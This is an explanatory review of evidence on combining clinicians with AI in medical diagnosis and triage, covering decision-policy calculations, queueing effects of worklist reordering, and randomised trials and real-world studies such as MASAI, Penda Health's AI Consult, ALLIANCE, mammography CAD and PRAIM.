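
Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, and its AI gives each one of four probabilities of disease. The figures below are invented.

| AI's probability (x) | Scans | AI alone correct | Clinician shown x correct, V(x) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 588 (98%) | 570 (95%) | AI |
| 20% | 200 | 160 (80%) | 168 (84%) | Clinician |
| 50% | 100 | 50 (50%) | 75 (75%) | Clinician |
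| 90% | 100 | 90 (90%) | 86 (86%) | AI |
| Total | 1,000 | 888 | 899 | 921 |

The AI alone gets 888 scans right, and clinicians who see the AI's probability on every scan get 899 right. Assigning each group of scans to either the AI or the clinicians, whichever does better on that group, raises the total to 921, and clinicians read only 300 scans.

Those 300 scans have an average probability of 30%. If the hospital told clinicians only this average, and V(0.3) were 80%, they would get 240 right instead of the 243 in the table. Showing the exact probability on the scans clinicians still read would therefore gain 3 correct decisions per 1,000 scans, compared with 22 from automating the rest.

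As with the dog X-rays, the choice can change if a miss does more harm than a false alarm. The AI clears all 600 scans in the first row, so its 12 errors are all missed diseases. Suppose the clinicians' 30 errors consist of 4 misses and 26 false alarms. Automating these scans then avoids 26 false alarms but adds 8 misses, so it does more harm than good if a miss is more than 3.25 times as harmful as a false alarm. The hospital can account for this by replacing V(x) with expected harm, but it needs separate counts of misses and false alarms.

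### The test was fact-checking, not medicine

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the method in an online experiment where members of the public, not clinicians, judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access, but participants could search the web.

In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each with the AI's probability displayed. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but their accuracy varied much less with the displayed probability than the AI's did. When the AI's probability was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI would have alone. The estimated curve of participants' accuracy was approximately convex, so the best policy was to automate the cases in those two ranges and show participants the exact probability for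 the rest.

In the second stage, new participants worked under five policies. The table compares their accuracy with the predictions from the first stage. For policies with automation, the figures include the statements the AI decided.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Average of the remaining statements | 74.8% | 74.7% |
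| People, on every statement | Exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People, on every statement | One of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People, on every statement | Average of all statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions put the policies in nearly the right order and were never wrong by more than 1.6 points. Two of the errors were larger than chance would easily explain. Participants with no AI help did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for people, which violates the assumption behind V(x). The other error arose because participants who saw exact probabilities on every statement did slightly worse than those in the first stage had.

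When people had to decide every case, showing them the AI's exact probability added 3.5 points. When the AI had already decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Showing three levels of probability, like a traffic light, worked as well as showing exact probabilities.

A hospital should not copy the cutoffs of 33% and 69%. The human and AI assessments in this task were only weakly correlated (0.13 to 0.20), whereas radiologists and image classifiers share most of their evidence. The participants also made a different mistake from the radiologists. They gave the AI nearly the right weight but were far too confident in their own information. If the type of error changes between tasks, a hospital has to estimate V(x) using its own clinicians.

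The method lets researchers estimate what a better AI would change without repeating the experiment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky combined the 2024 participants' curve with the output of GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, a leading model in mid-2026. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people but raise accuracy only to 86.7%, and having people decide every statement with the AI's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to one from GPT-4o. The specialists who used PULSE gave up many of their own answers, so clinicians may well follow a stronger AI more closely.

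### Why assistance has two baselines

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that an assisted workflow is worth keeping only if it beats both the unassisted clinician and the AI alone. Suppose clinicians alone are right on 80% of cases, the AI alone on 90%, and clinicians using the AI on 85%. The usual comparison, with unassisted clinicians, shows a gain of 5 points, but the clinicians have also introduced errors that the AI would not have made. If the AI alone were right on 82%, the same 85% would mean that the clinicians and the AI had each contributed.

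Khosravi and Huo reanalysed 8,723 readings in which the same clinician had judged the same case with and without AI. They scored each stated probability p as 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if absent, so a higher score is better. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Setting | Readings | Assisted clinician minus clinician alone | Assisted clinician minus AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
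| Chest X-ray, sessions two weeks apart, no context | 1,980 | +0.006 (0.003) | −0.018 (0.006) |
| Same, with context | 1,977 | +0.002 (0.003) | −0.014 (0.006) |
| Chest X-ray, AI always second, no context | 875 | +0.019 (0.007) | −0.025 (0.009) |
| Same, with context | 875 | +0.011 (0.008) | −0.016 (0.007) |
| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +0.084 (0.011) | −0.021 (0.011) |
| Melanoma, AI support with explanations | 1,508 | +0.071 (0.011) | −0.033 (0.011) |

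In all six settings, assisted clinicians scored higher than unassisted clinicians and lower than the AI. If a study had made only the usual comparison, between assisted and unassisted clinicians, the melanoma software would have looked like a clear success.

The six results are not independent, because the four chest X-ray settings reuse data from the radiology experiment of Agarwal and colleagues and both melanoma settings come from one other study. Where radiologists always read the X-ray first without the AI and then with it, part of the gain may come from looking at the X-ray again, which would explain why those gains are larger than in the sessions two weeks apart. The score also rewards well-calibrated probabilities, which gives an AI trained to produce them an advantage over a dermatologist who makes the right decision but sets the slider carelessly. The standard errors account for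 differences between clinicians but not for the choice of cases.

In the GPT-4 trial too, assisted physicians did better than unassisted ones but worse than GPT-4 alone. In a programming benchmark that Khosravi and Huo cite, however, the AI alone solved 0.7% of tasks, people alone solved 19%, and the two together solved 31%. Teams are more likely to do better than both people alone and the AI alone when the AI cannot do the job by itself.

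A hospital that already uses an AI sees only the results of assisted clinicians. It can store the AI's original output for every case at little cost, but it has to pay for extra readings to learn what clinicians would have concluded without the AI. Khosravi and Huo propose choosing cases for these readings at random, giving a higher chance to cases where the unaided answer is hard to predict, and then correcting the average for the unequal chances. Without this correction, a hospital that rereads only suspicious cases would misjudge its clinicians.

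### Moving one patient forward delays the others

Reordering the worklist avoids the problem of combining evidence if radiologists do not see the flag, but moving one patient up makes others wait longer, because a radiologist can read only so many scans an hour. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, modelled this at the FDA with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. They found that triage software can substantially delay patients who have an urgent condition that the software does not look for.

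The simplest version of such a model has one radiologist who finishes the current scan before opening a flagged one. Let S be the average reading time, ρ the share of the radiologist's time that is busy, and f the share spent on flagged scans. If scans arrive at random and reading times follow an exponential distribution with the same average for all scans, standard queueing theory gives these average waits:

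- without AI: ρS / (1 − ρ)
- flagged scans: ρS / (1 − f)
- unflagged scans: ρS / ((1 − f)(1 − ρ))

The software flagged 90 of 432 emergency head scans. If a reading takes 10 minutes and the radiologist is busy 80% of the time (both invented figures), patients wait 40 minutes on average without AI. With AI, flagged patients wait an average of 9.6 minutes and unflagged patients wait 48. The 90 flagged patients each save 30.4 minutes and the other 342 each lose 8, so the total waiting time doesn't change.

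The one patient whose bleed the software missed and any unflagged patient with a blocked brain artery also wait 8 minutes longer. A blocked artery is a kind of stroke that also needs fast treatment, but bleed-detection software does not look for it. The delay depends heavily on how busy the department is. If the radiologist were busy only half the time, unflagged patients would wait about 11 minutes instead of 10.

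Hospitals with software for several conditions can treat all flagged scans alike, which Mastrianni and colleagues call the priority protocol, or put the most urgent condition first, which they call the hierarchical protocol. Suppose the hospital in the example adds software for blocked arteries, which flags another 10% of scans. If all flagged scans are treated alike, every flagged patient waits 10.6 minutes. If suspected blocked arteries come first, those patients wait 8.7 minutes and patients with suspected bleeds wait 11.5. Under either protocol, the wait for unflagged patients rises to 53 minutes.

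Radiologists could also interrupt the scan they are reading whenever a flagged one arrives. With the original software alone, flagged patients would then wait 2 minutes, while the average unflagged scan would take 12 minutes to finish instead of 10. The formulas leave out any errors that interruptions cause. They also cover only the wait until a radiologist first opens the scan, and shortening that wait helps a patient little if the surgeon isn't available.

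### Dividing the work or keeping a clinician on every case

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists and AI should mostly work separately. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a broader case for separate roles in *Radiology* in 2025. They proposed that the AI might prepare the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or draft the report afterwards. A hospital could also divide the cases, with the AI handling clear ones and radiologists handling complex ones. Breast screening programmes have tested a related approach, in which a risk score determines how many radiologists read a mammogram.

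Dividing roles between the AI and the radiologist needs less evidence than dividing cases between them. If the AI drafts a report from a diagnosis the radiologist has already made, the radiologist does not have to weigh two overlapping opinions, and a radiologist still diagnoses every patient. The draft can contain errors, but the radiologist can check it against that diagnosis.

The argument for dividing cases between AI and clinicians is strongest when clinicians would otherwise give the AI's cases only a cursory review. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as 50% likely to be true. A clinician who glances at hundreds of scans that the AI has cleared may add little safety, and could spend that time on patients with difficult scans.

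The first of three arguments for keeping a clinician on every case is that clinicians know things the AI does not. For example, a cloudy area on a chest X-ray is probably pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. Context improved the radiologists' readings, and the best statistical combination of radiologist and AI did better than either alone. However, radiologists who saw the AI's output did not do as well as that combination. The argument is also weaker for language models, because they can read the patient's notes.

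Rare failures are another argument for keeping a clinician on every case. V(x) is an average over past cases, so it does not show when an unusual disease or a new scanner will make the AI confidently wrong. Checking for such failures takes many cases. If a hospital rereads 300 scans that the AI cleared and finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1% (the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number checked). Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 rereadings with no misses. A clinician on every case gives the hospital some chance of noticing a new kind of failure early, although breast-screening readers missed many cancers that the software had also missed.

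The remaining argument for having a clinician review every case is accountability. When a clinician signs every report, a patient harmed by a missed diagnosis knows who made the decision. If the AI clears a scan that nobody opens, the decision was made by whoever set the cutoff, possibly months earlier and for thousands of patients. A hospital would have to assign responsibility for the cutoff before automating any cases, because better accuracy doesn't settle who is responsible for a missed diagnosis.

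Experiments could resolve part of this disagreement. The case for separating radiologists from the AI's output depends on how they combine evidence now, and Agarwal and colleagues calculate that assistance would be the best choice for many more patients if radiologists combined it correctly. Nobody has yet shown that training can teach them to do so. Software could instead combine the radiologist's independent reading with the AI's probability. But radiologists who know that a formula will adjust their answer may start to exaggerate it, and neither of the two economic studies tested how they would respond.

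## Randomised trials in patient care

A randomised trial can show whether patients fare better under one workflow than another, which reader studies and models can't. It assigns the AI to patients or clinicians at random, so a difference in outcomes too large to be chance can be attributed to the workflow. In the Swedish trial below, the AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, while in the Kenyan trial it determined only when to alert a clinician.

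### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this double reading with a workflow in which AI software gave each mammogram a risk score. According to Lund University, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the software marked suspicious findings for them. The software therefore never cleared a woman without a radiologist reading her mammogram.

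Two earlier analyses of the trial found that the AI-supported workflow reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and detected 29% more cancers, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If workload means the number of readings, the AI group averaged 1.12 readings per woman instead of 2, so about 12% of the women still had two readers. A hospital where one radiologist already reads each mammogram can't expect this saving, because it has no second reading to remove.

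Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer dangerous ones go undetected, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They define these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the mammogram but missed, while others grew afterwards.

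The trial randomised 105,934 women in equal proportions and excluded 19 from the analysis. In the table, the interval-cancer rates come from HealthDay (2026) and the sensitivity and specificity come from epocrates. The last two rows are calculated from those figures, assuming equal group sizes.

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
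| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, and the AI-supported workflow met that standard. Several news accounts, including ecancer's, also report that it reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The counts in the table don't firmly support that claim. With 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% fewer to 19% more. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types, but these comparisons rely on even smaller counts.

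The increase in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. The AI-supported workflow found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared in that group over the following two years. Randomisation should have given both groups the same number of cancers at the start. Most of the extra 76 were therefore either cancers that double reading would have found in a later round or cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Earlier detection may save lives in the first case but leads to needless treatment in the second. If most were the first kind, the next round of screening should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

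The interval-cancer result addresses one concern about this workflow. A cancer that the software scores as low-risk gets only one reader, who probably sees no mark on it. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers were more likely to miss such cancers when they used the software. In MASAI, cancers missed this way would have shown up as interval cancers. Some may have been missed, but there is no sign that they outweighed the cancers that the AI helped radiologists find.

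### A tool that checks each step of a visit

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses a language model, GPT-4o, to check the officer's entries in the patient's electronic record.

Penda's first version, in February 2024, gave feedback only when officers clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers often failed to act on correct and useful feedback.

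In the second version, the model automatically reviews everything entered so far whenever an officer finishes one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications) and moves on. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the officer can open or ignore. Only a safety-critical problem interrupts the officer, with a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can still leave the decision unchanged. This is a clinician-first workflow repeated at each step of the visit.

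The model receives only what the officer has written. Misleading notes made GPT-4o less accurate in the simulations by Lopez and colleagues. AI Consult uses the model to criticise a record instead of producing its own list of diagnoses, which may make it less susceptible to misleading notes, but a symptom that the officer never asked about is still missing from the record.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it uncomfortable to change them. The radiologists who read dog X-rays were reluctant to reopen a finished reading even with no patient waiting. A second opinion may therefore need to arrive before the clinician has acted on the first.

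### What it took to get clinicians to respond

Korom and colleagues studied the second version as Penda introduced it, between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the officers in each of 15 clinics, so 57 officers had it and 49 did not. The main comparison covers 39,579 visits (the abstract gives 39,849). For officers without the tool, the AI ran in shadow mode, logging its alerts without showing them. This let Penda see which alerts each group would have left unresolved.

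At first, the tool made almost no difference by that measure. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. By the end, the figure was 20% for officers with the tool and still 40% for the others. Penda had made several changes in between:

- Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, after researchers watching officers at work found that feedback was arriving too late to use.
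- Managers coached officers to write their notes during the visit, because some had been completing them after the patient had gone to collect medication.
- A respected colleague at each clinic showed others how to use the tool, and training sessions covered real cases in which an alert had improved care.
- Each officer received a personal score for unresolved red alerts and a ranking against colleagues.

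Scoring officers on unresolved alerts rewards them for agreeing with the AI, which is risky if the AI is often wrong. Here the diagnosis alerts did track errors. Independent physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red diagnosis alert, 35% of those that ended with a yellow one and 21% of those that ended with a green one. For the choice of tests, however, the alert colours were unrelated to errors.

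The same physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The reduction in diagnostic errors implies that the share of visits with such an error fell from about 35% to 29%. In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant.

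Korom and colleagues take the larger effect in the second period as evidence that the coaching helped. But the reduction in treatment errors grew by only 8 points, with a standard error of nearly 5, and faster software and practice with the tool could explain some of that increase. The physicians judged errors from written records, and pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). A tool that prompts clinicians for missing details will improve the record even when the patient's care stays the same. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and co-wrote the paper.

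### Better records without clearly better outcomes

A second trial tested the tool's effect on patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool from April to July 2025. The alerts worked as before, but the trial added no incentives to follow them. The 9,691 patients didn't know which group their officer was in.

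The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial found no statistically significant effect.

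The raw results were slightly better for officers without the tool, but the adjusted result was better for those with it, probably because the two groups saw patients in different places. At one clinic, 329 of the trial's patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without. Adjusting for the clinic is sensible, but the estimate deserves extra caution because the adjustment changed its direction. Agweyu and colleagues put the plausible effect of the tool between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

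The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Few tools could achieve that in primary care, where many patients recover whatever the clinician does. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) notes that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths could require more than 100,000 patients.

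The effects on the officers' work were clearer. When physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, for the completeness of the notes and for the treatment plan. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be the AI's own writing. Despite the better ratings, the two groups were similar in correct antibiotic use, malaria prescriptions, and new diagnoses of high blood pressure and malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 cost of running the model. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

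Officers also ignored much good advice. The physicians rated 92% of the 1,000 red alerts they reviewed as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the physicians considered their response justified in only 28% of cases. This widespread under-reliance suggests that making clinicians acknowledge an alert does not make them act on it. About 4% of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so enforcing every alert would also cause some errors.

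The comparison may also understate the tool's effect. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network of clinics, so some of the officers assigned to work without the tool had probably just spent weeks using it. Officers with the tool in the earlier study had learned to avoid triggering red alerts, and the share of their visits in which the first check of any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%. If that learning lasted, it would have narrowed the gap between the trial's two groups.

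### Faster answers on three written cases

Software can also save time without changing accuracy, as it appeared to do in ALLIANCE, a trial reported in September 2026. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the trial, which has appeared only as a preprint. ALLIANCE tested Prof. Valmed, a language model with the European Union's CE mark, which allows it to be sold for medical use. The 82 physicians, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, came from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, and each diagnosed three cases of rheumatic disease. Because the cases were written, the trial measured physicians' answers rather than patients' health.

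Physicians answered first, then consulted either Prof. Valmed or conventional resources and answered again. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, physicians without Prof. Valmed could use any resource except a language model.

Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional resources. Without the second group, the 11-point gain would have looked like an effect of the software, though physicians could get as much from a search engine or textbook. The GPT-4 trial had no group using only conventional resources.

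Physicians using Prof. Valmed took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for those without it. It is uncertain whether they lost any accuracy. Even if every answer counts as independent, the difference could be anything from 14 points worse with the software to 10 points better. The results are also limited by the use of only three cases. The software alone was also right 33.3% of the time, which is what it would score if it always solved one case and never solved the other two. Three other cases could give a very different result.

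The software raised physicians' average confidence from 39% to 57%, far above their accuracy, although confidence also rose in the comparison group. The researchers found signs of substantial over-reliance on the software and little under-reliance, the reverse of the pattern with the red alerts in Kenya. The two situations differ because an officer in a busy clinic has to stop and change a plan to follow an alert, while a physician with an unfamiliar written case has gone to the software for an answer.

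### How to randomise a queue

Moving one patient forward on a worklist delays the rest, a problem the other trials don't have. The Geisinger test of reordering wasn't randomised, so it couldn't measure that delay.

Randomly moving up half of the flagged scans would overstate the time the software saves, because the scans left in place would wait longer than they would have without it. In the queueing example from the previous section, such a trial would show that moving up saved flagged patients 35 minutes, although using the software on every scan would save them only 30. The trial also could not measure the delay to unflagged patients, because none of them would be in a department without the software.

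A hospital can avoid both errors by randomising whole days or weeks, so that the software reorders either every scan or none during each period. It should exclude data from a short time at the start of each period, because scans left over from the previous period would make the comparison less clear. The trial should measure waiting times for everyone in the queue and time to treatment for patients with a bleed.

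The software should also run without showing radiologists the flag. If it both reorders the scans and shows the flag, researchers can't tell whether radiologists found more bleeds because they were less tired, because they saw urgent scans sooner, or because the flag showed them where to look.

### Testing a package and testing a sequence

The same limit applies to every trial in this section. Each compared one AI workflow with care that did not use the AI, so each tested a package:

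effect of the package = outcome with the AI in workflow A − outcome without the AI.

A hospital choosing a sequencing policy needs a different comparison:

effect of the sequence = outcome with the AI in workflow A − outcome with the same AI in workflow B.

An AI tool can improve care in a trial even if a different workflow would have worked better. For example, showing the AI's marks early might improve detection by 5% and showing them late might improve it by 8%, but a trial of early display alone would still count as a success. Comparing results from separate trials doesn't isolate the effect of the workflow, because the software, patients and clinicians also differ.

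MASAI tested a combined workflow that replaced two readers with one for most women and gave radiologists AI marks on the mammogram. One radiologist would normally find fewer cancers than two, so the marks probably more than made up for the missing reader. But radiologists may also have searched harder when they could tell that a mammogram had a high AI score. The trial supports using the whole workflow, but it gives no reason to think that showing marks before a radiologist's own reading works better than showing them afterwards.

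| Trial | What changed together |
|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues | Number of readers, risk scores, marks on the mammogram |
| Korom and colleagues | Automatic checks, coloured alerts, faster software, coaching, personal scores |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Automatic checks, coloured alerts, suggestions that officers could copy |
| ALLIANCE | Source of help and the time spent consulting it |

A trial of sequence would vary only when clinicians see the AI's output. With the head-scan software, radiologists would see the flag immediately for one group of scans, and only after saving a provisional reading for the other. The same radiologists would read both groups, using the same software version and cutoff. A third group read without AI would show whether either workflow was better than not using it.

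Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers instead of visits because they thought officers could not realistically switch between using the tool and working without it. Switching is easier in radiology, where the software can control when the flag appears on each scan. Randomising individual scans also lets the trial compare each radiologist with themselves. However, a radiologist who often sees the flag early might start to search less thoroughly even when it is hidden. Randomising whole shifts would reduce this spillover but would need more scans.

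Researchers would also need to know which patients had a bleed, including those whom both the radiologist and the AI had cleared. Specialists could reread every scan on which the two disagreed and a random sample of those on which they agreed, and researchers could check patients' later records for missed bleeds. In both groups, researchers should record the AI's output, the final decision and the time taken. In the clinician-first group, they should also record the provisional reading.

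Size is the main obstacle. If radiologists miss a share p₁ of bleeds in one workflow and p₂ in the other, the usual calculation for 80% power gives

bleeds needed in each group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

A trial needs about 430 bleeds in each group to detect a fall in the miss rate from 10% to 5%. If 12% of scans show a bleed, as in the table in the first section, that means about 3,600 scans in each group, which several hospitals could manage together. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% takes about 27,000 scans in each group. Differences are even harder to detect in breast screening because cancer is rarer. A trial as large as MASAI could reliably detect a difference between two sequences only if one found at least about a fifth more cancers than the other.

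Some trials have already moved towards this design. The GPT-4 trial randomised physicians to two orders of work with the same AI, although it used written cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of nudges, which are prompts or changes in presentation that steer people without restricting their choices. Both trials test how clinicians should use an AI, whereas most trials test whether they should have one. A trial of timing would be relatively simple to run in a hospital that already displays flags, since the hospital would use the same software for every patient and a radiologist would still read every scan.

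## What happened to systems in routine use

Long before the Swedish screening trial, US radiologists were using computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for it in 2002. According to NEJM Clinician, it was used on almost three quarters of US screening mammograms. CAD was intended as a second reader in a clinician-first workflow. Radiologists would finish their own reading, then switch on the marks and look again at any marked areas they had passed over.

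### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Reader studies of CAD were promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that earlier readers had cleared, 31 of them from women who later developed an interval cancer. The radiologists detected the cancer in 32.2% of readings without CAD and 42.1% with it. With CAD, they also recalled more of the women without cancer, up from 16.9% to 23.9%. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* used 100 sets of images, 30 of them showing cancer, and found that sensitivity rose by about 3 percentage points with CAD among both breast radiologists and residents.

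The number of false alarms per extra detection depends on how many women have cancer. In the first study, 58 more detections came with 118 more false alarms, or about two for each extra detection. If 1 woman in 100 has cancer, the same changes in sensitivity and recall would give 1 more detected cancer and 69 more false alarms per 1,000 women.

Results from practice were much worse. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* describes an analysis of more than 222,000 women screened at 43 US facilities from 1998 to 2002. After seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that period, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and their biopsies rose by 20%, but they still found about 4.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. A larger analysis, which NEJM Clinician summarises, covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres. Specificity fell by half a percentage point at the centres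 that adopted CAD, and sensitivity did not change.

Both analyses included years when film mammography was common, but CAD did no better with digital images. Between 2003 and 2009, a group of 271 US radiologists read about 496,000 digital mammograms with CAD and 130,000 without it. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and after adjustment the data are compatible with a sensitivity gain from CAD of at most about 1 percentage point.

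### Rival explanations for the failure

One explanation is that CAD produced too many false marks. In the reader study of 120 mammograms, it made an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked 73 of the 89 cases without cancer. Even if CAD helped radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, they would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. A radiologist who dismisses that many will probably dismiss some correct ones too.

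Another explanation is that radiologists didn't use CAD as a second reader. A radiologist who completes a reading before looking at the CAD marks, and then only adds findings, cannot become less sensitive, but nothing in a busy reading room enforces that order. Among the 107 radiologists who read some digital mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. They may have searched less carefully because they expected the software to mark any cancer, or dismissed a suspicious finding when no mark appeared.

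The patients whose mammograms were read with and without CAD could also have differed. Half of those 107 radiologists used CAD on at least 93% of their mammograms, so their unaided readings were exceptions and may have come from unusual sites or patients. The researchers adjusted for age, ethnicity and time since the last mammogram but could not adjust for everything, so the apparent loss of sensitivity is uncertain. Differences between patients are less likely to have hidden a large benefit in every one of these datasets.

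Early software and inexperience are weaker explanations. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the digital results. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, argued that CAD would still become an important tool if its designers addressed some neglected problems.

CAD looked better as a replacement for one of two readers. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a randomised trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers. A systematic review cited in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* found no difference in sensitivity between these two arrangements, but found that adding CAD to a single reader increased recalls.

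### An alert only after the radiologist clears the scan

A newer German system interrupts radiologists far less often. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and either could open it in a viewer with AI support from the company Vara.

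The software scores each mammogram and shows output only for scores at either extreme. It tags about 57% of mammograms as normal, and radiologists can see the tag in the worklist before they read the scan. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it shows nothing unless the radiologist clears the scan. It then displays an alert with the suspicious area marked, which the radiologist must accept or reject. Radiologists read the remaining scans without any AI output. The system is therefore AI-first for scans it tags as normal and clinician-first for the most suspicious ones.

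The AI group consisted of women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer. The alert appeared on 2,233 of their 260,739 examinations (under 1%). Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts (48%), recalled 541 women as a result and diagnosed 204 cancers. The radiologists who read dog X-rays revised their readings in only 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. The two studies differed in several ways, but the German radiologists saw alerts rarely, at the moment of decision, and had to respond before moving on.

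Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This claim is too strong, because a second radiologist also read each scan and might have caught some of them. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer.

After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still inside the milk ducts and may never spread. As in MASAI, some of the extra detections may therefore lead to unnecessary treatment. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8% (confidence interval −4.3% to 21.3%). The results do not include interval cancers, which take two to three years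 of follow-up to count.

The normal tag led radiologists to read faster, with a median of 16 seconds for a tagged scan and 30 seconds for a scan with no AI output. They still recalled 1,905 women whose scans had the tag and found 20 cancers among them, or about 1 in 95. About 1 in 6 of the other women they recalled had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the tagged scans, the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers detected than the control group and 15% fewer recalls. But those 20 cancers would have been missed, and radiologists would have lost the chance to catch any new kind of software failure in the tagged scans.

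### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM did not randomise anyone, and the radiologists' choice of software almost spoiled the comparison. Some used the AI viewer to read all the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the control group received more than its share of suspicious scans. They switched because, for much of the study, the AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once, and its annotations did not display properly for colleagues using other software.

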